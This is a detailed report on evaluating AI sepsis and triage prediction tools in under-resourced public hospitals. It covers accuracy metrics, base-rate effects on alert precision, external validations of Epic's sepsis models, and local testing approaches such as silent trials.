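# AI triage and decision tools in under-resourced public hospitals: evaluation, clinician override and drift monitoring

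## What the tools do and what these hospitals lack

AI triage and decision tools are computer programs that use a patient's data to advise staff on how urgently the patient needs care, how likely the patient is to get worse, what an image shows, or what to do next. Hospitals have used simple statistical versions for decades. Newer tools use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from the records of past patients, and they now reach public hospitals with few staff and little money. In this report, an under-resourced hospital is one, in a rich or a poor country, that has no staff or budget of its own for testing and monitoring such tools. A good tool can help staff find the sickest person in a crowded waiting room, but a hospital with nobody to check the tool may not notice if it directs them to the wrong person.

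### Four kinds of tool

A triage score is calculated when a patient arrives at the hospital. It uses the patient's age, main complaint and vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature, oxygen level), and in some products the nurse's typed notes. It gives an urgency category, or the probability of an event such as death or admission to intensive care. The mathematics can be simple. Logistic regression, for example, turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. In *Exploring an AI-driven dynamic triage system for real-time patient risk reassessment*, a narrative review of emergency care in poorer countries, Nwadinigwe, Oduoye and colleagues (2026) consider it a practical choice where data are patchy. Methods that combine many small models often do better on large datasets.

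Deterioration and sepsis alerts use similar inputs, but the software recalculates a patient's risk as new vital signs and laboratory results arrive, and flags the patient once the risk reaches a set level. Sepsis, life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection, is a common target because early treatment matters and the early signs are vague. Predicting inpatient risks of this general kind is the most common clinical use of AI risk models in the United States. Among hospitals that used any such model in 2023, 92% used one for this purpose, according to a September 2025 data brief from ONC, the federal office for health information technology.

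Image readers estimate the probability that an X-ray, scan or heart tracing shows a given abnormality, and often mark the suspicious area. In a 2025 survey of US hospitals, 55% reported using AI to help interpret medical images (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Of those hospitals, 73% got their image readers only from sources other than their electronic records supplier.

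Language-model advisers are the newest kind of tool. They take a clinician's written note and return text, such as a diagnosis to consider, a test the note leaves out or a warning about a dose. This text is harder to compare with a patient's outcome than a predicted risk of 40%, so a hospital must first decide which replies count as correct. It is also hard to say how many hospitals use these advisers. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI (software that produces new text or images) in 2025, but the most common use by far was turning recorded consultations into notes. Their category of "clinical decision support", at 54%, includes both generative tools and older predictive ones.

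### Triage and its two errors

Triage means sorting patients by urgency when more people need care than the staff can treat at once. A clinician assigns each arriving patient a category, which determines who is treated first. Rich countries tend to use five-level scales. The World Health Organization, Médecins Sans Frontières and the International Committee of the Red Cross developed a simpler three-colour scale for poorer settings, the Interagency Integrated Triage Tool, which health workers apply without AI. *Triage systems in low-resource emergency care settings* (Mitchell, O’Reilly and colleagues, 2025) reviews the tool's record in Papua New Guinea, where median assessment times ranged from 94 to 214 seconds across hospitals.

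Under-triage means giving an urgent patient too low a category, so that the patient may get worse while waiting. Over-triage means giving too high a category to a patient who could safely wait. When the department is full, over-triage also delays urgent patients, because they queue behind people who did not need to go first.

These errors are harder to count than to define because there is no definitive measure of urgency. Many researchers use hospital admission as a proxy, counting a low-category patient who is admitted as under-triaged and a high-category patient who goes home as over-triaged. Mitchell and colleagues object that a patient's need for admission is different from their need for prompt treatment. An elderly patient with a slowly worsening leg ulcer may need admission but can wait an hour for it, while a child with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes but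 may go home that night. Even if a triage tool ranks both patients correctly, a hospital that judges it by admissions will count both decisions as errors.

The Papua New Guinea researchers instead listed diagnoses that demand urgent treatment, such as a ruptured ectopic pregnancy or a heart attack, and measured the share of those patients that the scale identified. It was 70.0%, 70.8% and 77.8% at three emergency departments. The samples were small (the 95% confidence interval for the first figure is 50.6% to 85.3%), but triage in richer places is not clearly better. An earlier systematic review, mostly of studies from well-resourced hospitals, found that triage scales identified between 36% and 74% of severe sepsis cases. Nwadinigwe and colleagues cite earlier papers that put under-triage at 25% to 30% in some low-resource settings.

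Human triage misses many urgent patients, so a fair test of an AI triage score has to compare it with human triage. Staff miss some of these patients because a triage category describes one moment, and a patient who arrives early in an illness may look well. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that staff triage waiting patients again. Deterioration alerts are meant to automate that reassessment.

### How to measure whether a tool is right

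To test a tool, staff must judge its output against a reference outcome, such as sepsis confirmed by a doctor's review of the chart. The table lists ten invented patients, with the risk a sepsis alert gave each one and the reference outcome. The tool flags patients whose risk is at or above the alert threshold of 50%.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Flagged | Sepsis on chart review |
|---|---|---|---|
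| A | 90% | yes | yes |
| B | 80% | yes | yes |
| C | 70% | yes | no |
| D | 60% | yes | yes |
| E | 50% | yes | no |
| F | 40% | no | no |
| G | 30% | no | yes |
| H | 20% | no | no |
| I | 10% | no | no |
| J | 10% | no | no |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Four patients had sepsis (A, B, D and G) and the tool flagged three of them, so sensitivity is 3/4, or 75%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool leaves unflagged. Six patients did not have sepsis and the tool left four of them unflagged, so specificity is 4/6, or 67%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. The tool flagged five patients and three of them had sepsis, so PPV is 3/5, or 60%.

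All three figures depend on the threshold. If the hospital lowers it to 30%, the tool also flags F and G. Sensitivity rises to 100% because the tool now flags every patient with sepsis, but specificity falls to 50% and PPV to 57%. Any threshold low enough to flag patient G also flags three people who do not have sepsis.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the tool scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. With four septic and six non-septic patients, there are 24 possible pairs. Septic patients A and B outscore all six non-septic patients, D outscores five and G outscores three, which makes 20 pairs out of 24 and an AUROC of 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Vendors often quote AUROC, and it is useful for comparing tools, but a hospital can't use it to work out how many alerts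 its nurses will get, because it doesn't take the alert threshold into account.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. The five flagged patients had an average predicted risk of 70%, and 60% of them had sepsis. The five unflagged patients had an average predicted risk of 22%, and 20% of them had sepsis. Ten patients are too few to interpret these gaps, but the method is the same with ten thousand. Calibration can fail without changing the AUROC. If a software fault halved every risk in the table, the ranking would not change, so the AUROC would still be 0.83. But the highest score would be 45%, and the alert would never fire because its threshold is 50%.

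### The example hospital

A sepsis rate of four in ten is far higher than any emergency department has, and the rate matters a great deal. The calculations from here on use an invented public hospital with 120 emergency visits a day, where 2.5% of patients, or three a day, have sepsis. The hospital has bought a sepsis alert whose vendor claims 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and nobody on its staff has the job of checking.

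Over ten days the hospital has 1,200 visits, 30 of them by patients with sepsis. If the vendor's claims hold, the alert flags 24 of the 30 and misses six. It also flags 10% of the 1,170 patients without sepsis, which is 117 people. Staff therefore get 141 alerts, about 14 a day, and 24 of those are right:

PPV = 24 / (24 + 117) = 17%

About one in six alerts at this hospital is correct, though a manager who hears "90% specificity" may well expect nine in ten. The alert can still be useful, since a flagged patient is nearly seven times as likely to have sepsis as the average arriving patient, and a nurse might reasonably think 14 quick checks a day worth doing. To estimate what share of alerts would be correct, the hospital needed its own sepsis rate as well as the vendor's two percentages.

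Real hospitals show the same effect. Mitchell and colleagues report how well the manual three-colour scale predicted admission at three hospitals in Papua New Guinea. Admission is a poor proxy for urgency, but the arithmetic is the same. Mount Hagen had the highest sensitivity (86.5%) and specificity (84.6%) of the three, but the lowest PPV (12.2%). ANGAU Memorial had a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of only 66.3%, yet its PPV was 30.2%. The PPVs differ this way because a much smaller share of patients was admitted at Mount Hagen, about 2.4% compared with about 15% at ANGAU, as implied by the published figures. Gerehu, which had limited capacity to diagnose or admit, fell in between, with a PPV of 24.1% for admission or transfer.

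The calculation for the example hospital uses the vendor's unverified figures for sensitivity and specificity, which for sepsis alerts also vary between hospitals. Measuring them locally requires people, data and some cooperation from the vendor.

### What is missing

North Country HealthCare in rural northern Arizona is a network of clinics, not a hospital, but it has the same difficulties as many small hospitals. It runs 13 primary care clinics and two mobile units for 55,000 people, and in some places it is the only provider. Jennifer Cortes, its medical officer for quality and population health, told the trade outlet Healthcare Dive that she would like to use AI to reduce her colleagues' paperwork. But "even if you’re not talking about AI, we’re behind," she said. The clinics' Wi-Fi is sometimes unreliable, and the vendor of their electronic record system will stop supporting it in a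 few years, so the staff who might install an AI tool will first have to replace that system.

Few providers of this kind have data scientists either. Mark Sendak of the Duke Institute for Health Innovation told Healthcare Dive that hiring one probably makes no sense for some of them, because the salary is high and the work brings in no patient revenue. US community health centres had a net margin of 1.6% in 2023, down from 4.5% the year before. A data scientist would normally do the previous section's calculations on a few thousand real records, and would notice if the alert stopped firing.

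A nurse at a public hospital in Irbid, Jordan, told interviewers for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, "We still have wards where we write on paper." Not every nursing station has a computer. Software that calculates risk from an electronic record can't work in such a ward unless somebody types in the readings, which adds work for the nurses it is meant to help. Most US hospitals do not have this problem. In 2017, 93% of small rural US hospitals already had certified electronic record software, according to Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*.

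Surveys elsewhere support the nurse's account, which is weak evidence on its own. *Health professionals’ readiness for and factors influencing electronic medical record systems implementation* reports that of 384 staff at public hospitals in two zones of southern Ethiopia, 40.9% had a computer in their office, 3.6% had internet access there and 5.5% had IT support staff. *Status of Digital Health Technology Adoption in 5 Vietnamese Hospitals* found that systems for administration and billing were widespread but complete medical records were rare. A hospital like that can lack the data a sepsis alert needs, even if it looks digital to a vendor.

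Even when a hospital has a record system, staff may not fill it in. Nwadinigwe and colleagues cite hospitals in poorer countries where staff recorded vital signs for fewer than 25% of children. A triage score built on vital signs would lack proper input for the rest.

Laboratory results can also be unavailable or late. *Facility readiness for decentralized Package of Essential Noncommunicable Disease Interventions-Plus (PEN-Plus) care* reports that only three of 16 facilities in nine lower-income countries could offer the standard blood test for long-term sugar control in diabetes. If a white-cell count takes six hours to come back, a sepsis alert that uses it runs without it until then. Depending on how the developer wrote the software, it either assumes a normal value or produces no score, and staff at the bedside may not be able to tell which. Good evidence on how often this happens in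 under-resourced hospitals is hard to find.

*Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* describes some low-income hospitals that still have analogue X-ray machines, whose films must be digitized before an AI tool can read them, and some that lack the bandwidth to send large image files to a remote server. In *Healthcare Providers’ Perceptions and Multi-Level Determinants of Adoption*, Ethiopian clinicians who discussed an AI tool for reading heart tracings put reliable internet and electricity first among the tool's needs.

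A hospital with one of these shortages may not have the others, so a general list of what poor hospitals lack can't replace an inspection of the hospital in question. Nearly all of the 16 facilities in the nine-country survey had a working computer and internet access, but only 11 had had power throughout the previous week. In the Ethiopian hospitals, 96.1% of staff reported a standby generator.

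The best evidence that these hospitals lack bargaining power is indirect. Among independent US hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, only 23% had models they had built themselves, while 82% had models from their record vendor, according to ONC. Among users in multi-hospital systems, 55% had models of their own. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, who led a national study of hospitals' AI use, said that less well-funded hospitals buy such products "off the shelf" and that the products may suit a different patient population. We can infer with some confidence that a small hospital that depends on one company for both its records and its alerts has little leverage when it asks for test results or a different threshold.

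### How many US hospitals use and test these tools

The United States is the only country in these sources with repeated national figures. They come from a supplement to the American Hospital Association's annual survey and cover predictive AI, meaning models that classify patients or give them a risk score. ONC reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The 2024 share was 37% among independent hospitals and 86% among members of multi-hospital systems. It was 44% among government-owned hospitals and 80% among private non-profit ones.

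Richwine and colleagues report 69% for 2025. This does not show a decline, because they counted respondents who answered "don't know" as non-users, whereas ONC excluded them, and they included tools that run outside the record system.

Not every hospital that uses predictive models evaluates them locally, meaning on its own patients and data. Two analyses of the same 2023 survey seem to conflict on how many do. Nong and her colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them locally for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients than for others. The corresponding figures in the federal brief are 80% and 73%.

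Most of the gap comes from which hospitals each team counted. The survey asked what share of its models a hospital had evaluated on its own data, with the answers all, most, some, few, none and don't know. The higher federal figures include every hospital that had tested at least a few models. Nong's figures, as Gulamali and colleagues explain, include only hospitals that had tested most or all of them. When ONC applies that stricter standard, it gets 63% and 44%. The remaining two-point difference on accuracy could come from how each team handled blank or "don't know" answers, though that is a guess.

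| Analysis | Survey year | What counts as testing | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONC | 2023 | at least a few models | 80% | 73% |
| ONC | 2023 | all or most models | 63% | 44% |
| Nong and colleagues | 2023 | all or most models | 61% | 44% |
| ONC | 2024 | at least a few models | 82% | 74% |
| ONC | 2024 | all or most models | 71% | 57% |

The stricter standard is more useful for patient safety, because a hospital that has tested its appointment scheduler but not its sepsis alert still meets the looser one. Even under the stricter standard, figures vary between analyses. For 2024, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 65.6% of hospitals using models had tested most or all of them for accuracy, about five points below the figure in the federal brief. The paper covers a larger group of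 hospitals using models, including some that ran them outside the record system.

All of these numbers are self-reported. The survey was sent to each hospital's chief executive, to be filled in by the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. About half of hospitals replied in 2024, and the published methods describe no check on the answers. The question did not specify how many patients a test had to include or who had to do it, so a hospital could answer "yes" after a careful study of 5,000 visits or after a few hours with a vendor's spreadsheet. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had tested them for bias. If the 15% and the 82% who reported some accuracy testing are shares of the same group, only about 3% said their hospital had done none. Some of the untested tools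 are probably at hospitals that answered "don't know".

The averages also hide lower testing rates at independent hospitals, the group that matters most here. Among independent hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 41% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 31% for bias, compared with 76% and 62% of system members. The share testing for accuracy had risen ten points since 2023 among system members but had not risen among independents. Nong's team suggested that hospitals might skip this testing for reasons including cost, a lack of technical capacity and a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Any one of these would be enough to keep a hospital like the example hospital from testing its models.

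## Why accuracy measured elsewhere may not hold locally

A hospital that can't test its own sepsis alert has to rely on accuracy figures from elsewhere. The best-known case where such figures failed is Epic Systems' first sepsis model, released in 2018. Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record software, built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

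*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and reported an AUROC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figure. Sensitivity was 33% and positive predictive value was 12%. The model flagged a patient whom clinicians had not given timely antibiotics in only 183 of 2,552 sepsis cases (7%).

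Several things can open a gap like this, and they do not all push in the same direction.

### A different share of sick patients

The simplest cause is that PPV depends on how common the condition is among the patients being assessed. At the example hospital, where 2.5% of patients have sepsis, the vendor's claimed sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90% give a PPV of only 17%.

Now suppose the vendor measured PPV at a referral hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis. Of 120 patients, 12 are septic. The alert flags 9.6 of them and 10.8 of the other 108, so PPV is 9.6/20.4, or 47%. The vendor could truthfully report that nearly half its alerts are right, even though five in six would be wrong at the example hospital.

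| Sepsis rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | All alerts a day | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.9 | 11.9 | 12.8 | 7% |
| 2.5% | 2.4 | 11.7 | 14.1 | 17% |
| 10% | 9.6 | 10.8 | 20.4 | 47% |

The 0.9% in the top row comes from *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), which tested version 2 of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system. Sepsis was involved in 0.9% of visits at the system's two critical access hospitals (a US category of small, mostly rural hospital), compared with 3.9% at its academic centres. The model ranked patients about equally well in both places, with AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.88. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity, was 0.12 at the small hospitals and 0.25 at the academic ones. The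 small-hospital figures are based on only 102 septic patients.

### Different illnesses

The calculation above holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but both depend on who the patients are. A septic patient is much harder to distinguish from a patient recovering from major surgery than from someone with a sprained ankle, because the surgical patient may also have a fever, a fast pulse and an abnormal blood count.

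At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. The sepsis model's AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The overall figure is higher in large part because it includes people who were never likely to have sepsis.

A study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals found a similar pattern with version 1. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. That is mildly encouraging for a small hospital, although its low sepsis rate will still lower PPV.

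*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of version 2, shows both effects. It followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the score at each site at which the model caught 60% of septic patients.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Score that gives 60% sensitivity | PPV at that score |
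|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (academic) | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon (academic) | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia (academic and community) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland (safety-net) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth, whose patients were most like those of an under-resourced hospital, had the best AUROC, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The difference in thresholds between sites matters more in practice. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its septic patients, so it would have caught fewer if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37.

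Even within one hospital, the clinical variables associated with sepsis differ between services. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95.1% of the variables examined had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Statistical significance depends partly on the number of patients, so these percentages may exaggerate the difference. Lactate, a blood chemical that often rises when tissues lack oxygen, was the only variable with a consistent association across all nine services.

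All the tests of Epic's model described here took place in the United States, so they don't measure how well it would perform in a hospital where malaria or tuberculosis causes many of the fevers. There, the model would have to distinguish sepsis from illnesses that were probably rare in the records its developers used.

### Different definitions of sepsis

No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so researchers write rules that search the electronic record for signs of it. Dutta and colleagues applied three common rules to the same model and the same 198,494 encounters.

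| Definition | Main use | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Median time from arrival to onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 4.1 hours |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 5.8 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 1.7 hours |

The choice of rule for defining sepsis changed the AUROC by 0.09, nearly as much as the difference between Michigan and MetroHealth. It also changed when sepsis is deemed to begin, so for a typical patient, an alert three hours after arrival would come before onset under SEP-1 but after it under the Adult Sepsis Event rule.

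Part of the 2021 dispute over Epic's first sepsis model was about how to define sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. A hospital that reads "AUROC 0.85" in a brochure therefore needs to ask what the vendor counted as sepsis and when it considered sepsis to have begun.

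### Tests that come late or never

Many definitions of sepsis depend on what clinicians order. Wong and colleagues' version of Sepsis-3 counts an infection only if someone ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and the patient received antibiotics. They acknowledge that this leaves out septic patients who went untreated.

A hospital that runs few cultures could leave out many septic patients, because those without a culture would count as free of sepsis. The evaluation would record an alert for such a patient as a false alarm and a missed case as a correct negative. The hospital's sensitivity figure could therefore cover only the patients its doctors had already recognized as septic.

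Missing tests also affect the score itself. Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2's scores in the first hour if a complete blood count has not come back, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of septic patients across sites, and 20.0% at MetroHealth. If we count them as missed, MetroHealth's sensitivity falls from 60% to 48%. An alert could have given little warning for these patients, since they met the criteria so soon after arrival, but a manager needs the lower figure to know what share of all septic patients the tool will find in time. With the same share of unusable scores, the example hospital's 80% would become 64%.

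Software can also replace missing data with a normal value. At Mass General Brigham, when the record had no entry for oxygen delivery, the model received "room air", meaning the patient was breathing without extra oxygen. This is reasonable where nurses always chart oxygen, but in a hospital where they often don't, the model could underestimate how sick a patient on oxygen is.

### Scores that rise after a clinician acts

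Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the alert that follows only repeats the doctor's own suspicion, though it looks like a correct prediction in a retrospective test.

The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* reports how the tool's accuracy in 77,000 hospitalized adults depended on when its scores were taken. The AUROC was 0.87 using scores from the whole stay, 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and 0.53, barely better than chance, using only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

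Version 2 seems to have less of this problem. Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, and AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues found no fall in AUROC when they cut off the scores at the first culture or antibiotic order, but a fall from 0.89 to 0.75 with the cutoff at the first lactate order. Part of that fall may come from a change in which patients remained in the analysis, since precision rose at the same time. Still, alerts may also come late in a hospital whose doctors order tests late.

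### Two county emergency departments in Houston

Harris Health is a public health system in Houston whose emergency patients are mostly Hispanic or Black and have low incomes. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined alerts from version 1 of the model at Harris Health's two emergency departments in 2023, using Epic's recommended threshold. Of 145,885 adult visits, 5,433 (3.7%) met the Sepsis-3 definition. The alert appeared in 7,183 visits.

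The alert flagged 2,253 of the septic patients at some point in their hospital stay, a sensitivity of 41.5%. Its PPV was 31.4%. At the example hospital, an alert with the same sensitivity would flag about 12 of the 30 septic patients in ten days, half as many as the vendor's claim implies.

Many of the Houston alerts came too late to help. Half of the 2,253 patients already had sepsis when the alert appeared, and the median warning time was zero minutes. When the researchers counted only sepsis that began within six hours after an alert, they found 550 cases, a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6%.

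The researchers calculated the 14.7% sensitivity oddly, dividing the 550 patients who had an alert in the six hours before sepsis by 3,730, the sum of those 550 and the 3,180 septic patients who never had an alert. They counted the other 1,703 septic patients, whose alerts fell outside the six hours, as patients without sepsis and their alerts as false alarms. Dividing by all 5,433 septic patients gives 10.1%. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of patients with an alert in those six hours as 1,126, which would make sensitivity 20.7%. The two counts can't both be right, but even with the higher one, about four in five septic patients had no timely warning.

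Specificity was 95.3%, but the researchers also simulated an alert that fired at random, and its specificity was 95.5%. When sepsis is rare, any alert that seldom fires will not fire for most patients without sepsis.

The alert was live during the study, so it may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that later counted towards the definition of sepsis. That would make the model look better than it was. The study covers one health system and an old version of the product, but its setting resembles an under-resourced hospital more than the settings of most sepsis research do.

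### One score per stay, or every score

Epic's sepsis model recalculates a patient's risk every 15 minutes, so a two-day stay produces 192 scores. Researchers can reduce each stay to a single score or judge every score separately. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from both methods for 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, where version 2 of the model was running with its output hidden from staff. The AUROC was 0.86 per stay but 0.62 per prediction. The PPV was 14.5% per stay, or about six false alerts for each true one, and 4% per prediction, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

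Four invented patients show how this can happen. The tool scores each of them every eight hours and flags scores of 50 or more.

| Patient | Hour 0 | Hour 8 | Hour 16 | Hour 24 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 70 | 60 | 20 | 55 | sepsis at hour 30 |
| X | 60 | 30 | 65 | – | sepsis at hour 20 |
| Y | 40 | – | – | – | home at hour 5 |
| Z | 30 | 45 | – | – | home at hour 14 |

Tuttle and colleagues scored each stay by the patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or at any time if the patient did not develop sepsis. This gives scores of 55 for W, 65 for X, 40 for Y and 45 for Z. Both septic patients, W and X, score higher than Y and Z, so the AUROC is 1. The tool flags only W and X, so the PPV is 100%.

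Scoring every prediction means checking whether sepsis began within eight hours after each of the ten scores. It did after only two, W's 55 and X's 65. Five scores reached 50, including these two, so PPV is 2/5, or 40%. Pairing each of the two with the eight other scores gives 16 pairs. The score followed by sepsis is higher in 12 of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. The by-stay method ignored three early false alarms (W's 70 and 60, and X's 60), although a nurse would have had to respond to all three.

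Length of stay adds to the effect. In the Boston data, the median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for patients with it, so most patients without sepsis had little time to trigger a false alarm.

Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the per-prediction AUROC fell to 0.53. They think early false alarms silenced later, correct ones.

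The gap is smaller in other studies. Dutta and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.89 per encounter and 0.84 per prediction for sepsis within eight hours, and Wong and colleagues got per-prediction AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. The Boston hospitals used the model without adapting it to their own patients, which may explain some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also used a different method, calculating accuracy separately for each hour after admission and averaging the results.

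A nurse deciding whether to leave another patient to respond to an alert needs to know the per-prediction positive predictive value (PPV). Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours, or four to eight to find one who develops it at any later point in the stay. Muting alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but PPV stayed low.

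### Adapting a model to each site

Researchers at Northwell Health pooled outside tests of Epic's prediction tools and found a mean AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. An Epic spokesperson replied that most of those tests used first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. The spokesperson also said the current sepsis model has "built-in localization capabilities" to deal with differences between sites. Localization here means retraining the model on a hospital's own past records.

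Version 2 did better than version 1 at all four of Wong and colleagues' sites, where version 1 ran in the background on the same patients and had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. But all four sites had localized version 2 before the study began, so the spread in their results remained even after localization, and the study can't show how version 2 performs without it.

Localization also needs data and skilled people. Mass General Brigham trained its version on about 250,000 encounters. The example hospital, with 43,800 emergency visits a year, would need nearly six years to collect that many. Fewer may be enough, but none of these studies tested how few. In August 2025, by Epic's own count, more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using version 1, which is not localized.

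### A model that kept its accuracy

The best evidence that a model can stay accurate at other hospitals comes from Sepsis Watch, which Duke University built from its own patient records of 2014 and 2015. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, ran it on 205,005 past encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, compared with 0.88 and 0.94 in earlier tests at Duke. The model was therefore about as accurate in another state and in a later period that included the COVID-19 pandemic. Its accuracy was also similar for Black and white patients.

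An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives the figures by site. At a threshold that caught 60% of septic patients, PPV was between 16% and 24%, and the average warning time was between three and five hours. The site with the highest AUROC, a standalone emergency department, had the lowest PPV. With each site's threshold set to give a PPV of 20%, sensitivity was 76% at the largest department and 27% at the standalone one. The model's ranking of patients transferred well, but each site still needed its own threshold.

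The Sepsis Watch result shows that a model does not always get worse when it moves to a new hospital, but there are reasons for caution. Several of the researchers work at Duke, which built the model. They tested it on old records, left out patients who became septic within an hour of arrival, and used a different definition of sepsis from the Epic studies, so the AUROCs are not directly comparable. Summa is a 1,300-bed system in which 5% of patients are uninsured, so it is very different from most under-resourced hospitals. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a review of sepsis treatment, notes that such results remain uncommon among sepsis models.

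### Triage scores

There is less evidence on AI triage. The systematic review *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, October 2026) found 27 studies of digital triage, but only four were similar enough to combine. These four tested how well AI models predicted critical illness or deterioration in adult emergency patients. The pooled AUROC was 0.874, and in each study the AI model scored 0.065 to 0.120 higher than conventional triage.

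For a hospital thinking of buying such a tool, the review's prediction interval is more useful than its average. It suggests that the AUROC at a new site would probably fall between 0.803 and 0.922, though this range is itself uncertain because it is based on only four studies. The reviewers also rated the risk of bias in 14 prediction-model studies as low in one, unclear in seven and high in six. Few of the studies had tested their model at outside hospitals.

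Ashour and colleagues do not report accuracy separately by country income or for low-resource hospitals. Of the 13 studies in their accuracy analysis, four compared AI with the Korean triage scale and two with the main American one. A district hospital that uses the three-colour scale cannot tell from the pooled results whether an AI score would sort its patients better than its nurses already do.

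## Testing a tool locally with few staff

A hospital can find out how well a tool sorts its own patients with about three weeks of data and 100 to 140 hours of doctors' time, nearly all of it spent reading charts. A hospital with few staff therefore has to choose carefully which charts to read, and some of its results will be much more certain than others.

### Stating the decision and checking the inputs

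Before collecting any data, the hospital should write down which decision it wants the tool to change. At the example hospital, a triage nurse decides whether to call a doctor to a patient within ten minutes or leave the patient in the queue. The sepsis alert can only change that decision if it appears while the patient is still waiting. The hospital should count any later alert as too late, even if it is correct.

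Staff then check that the tool's inputs exist and arrive in time. Using the vendor's list of inputs, a clerk checks 100 recent visits and notes whether each input is in the record and when someone entered it. Suppose the clerk finds a full set of vital signs within 30 minutes for 85 of the 100 patients, but a white-cell count within two hours for only 40. The hospital can then ask the vendor what score the software gives a patient with no white-cell count. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, advises hospitals to ask vendors for clinical validation data and known failure modes before choosing a product.

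### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live patients while the staff treating them can't see its output. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, argue that hospitals underuse such trials, which can test accuracy, the choice of threshold and the fit with daily work. Running the tool on old records is quicker, but those records contain results that arrived after the decision, so the tool may use information that wasn't available at the time.

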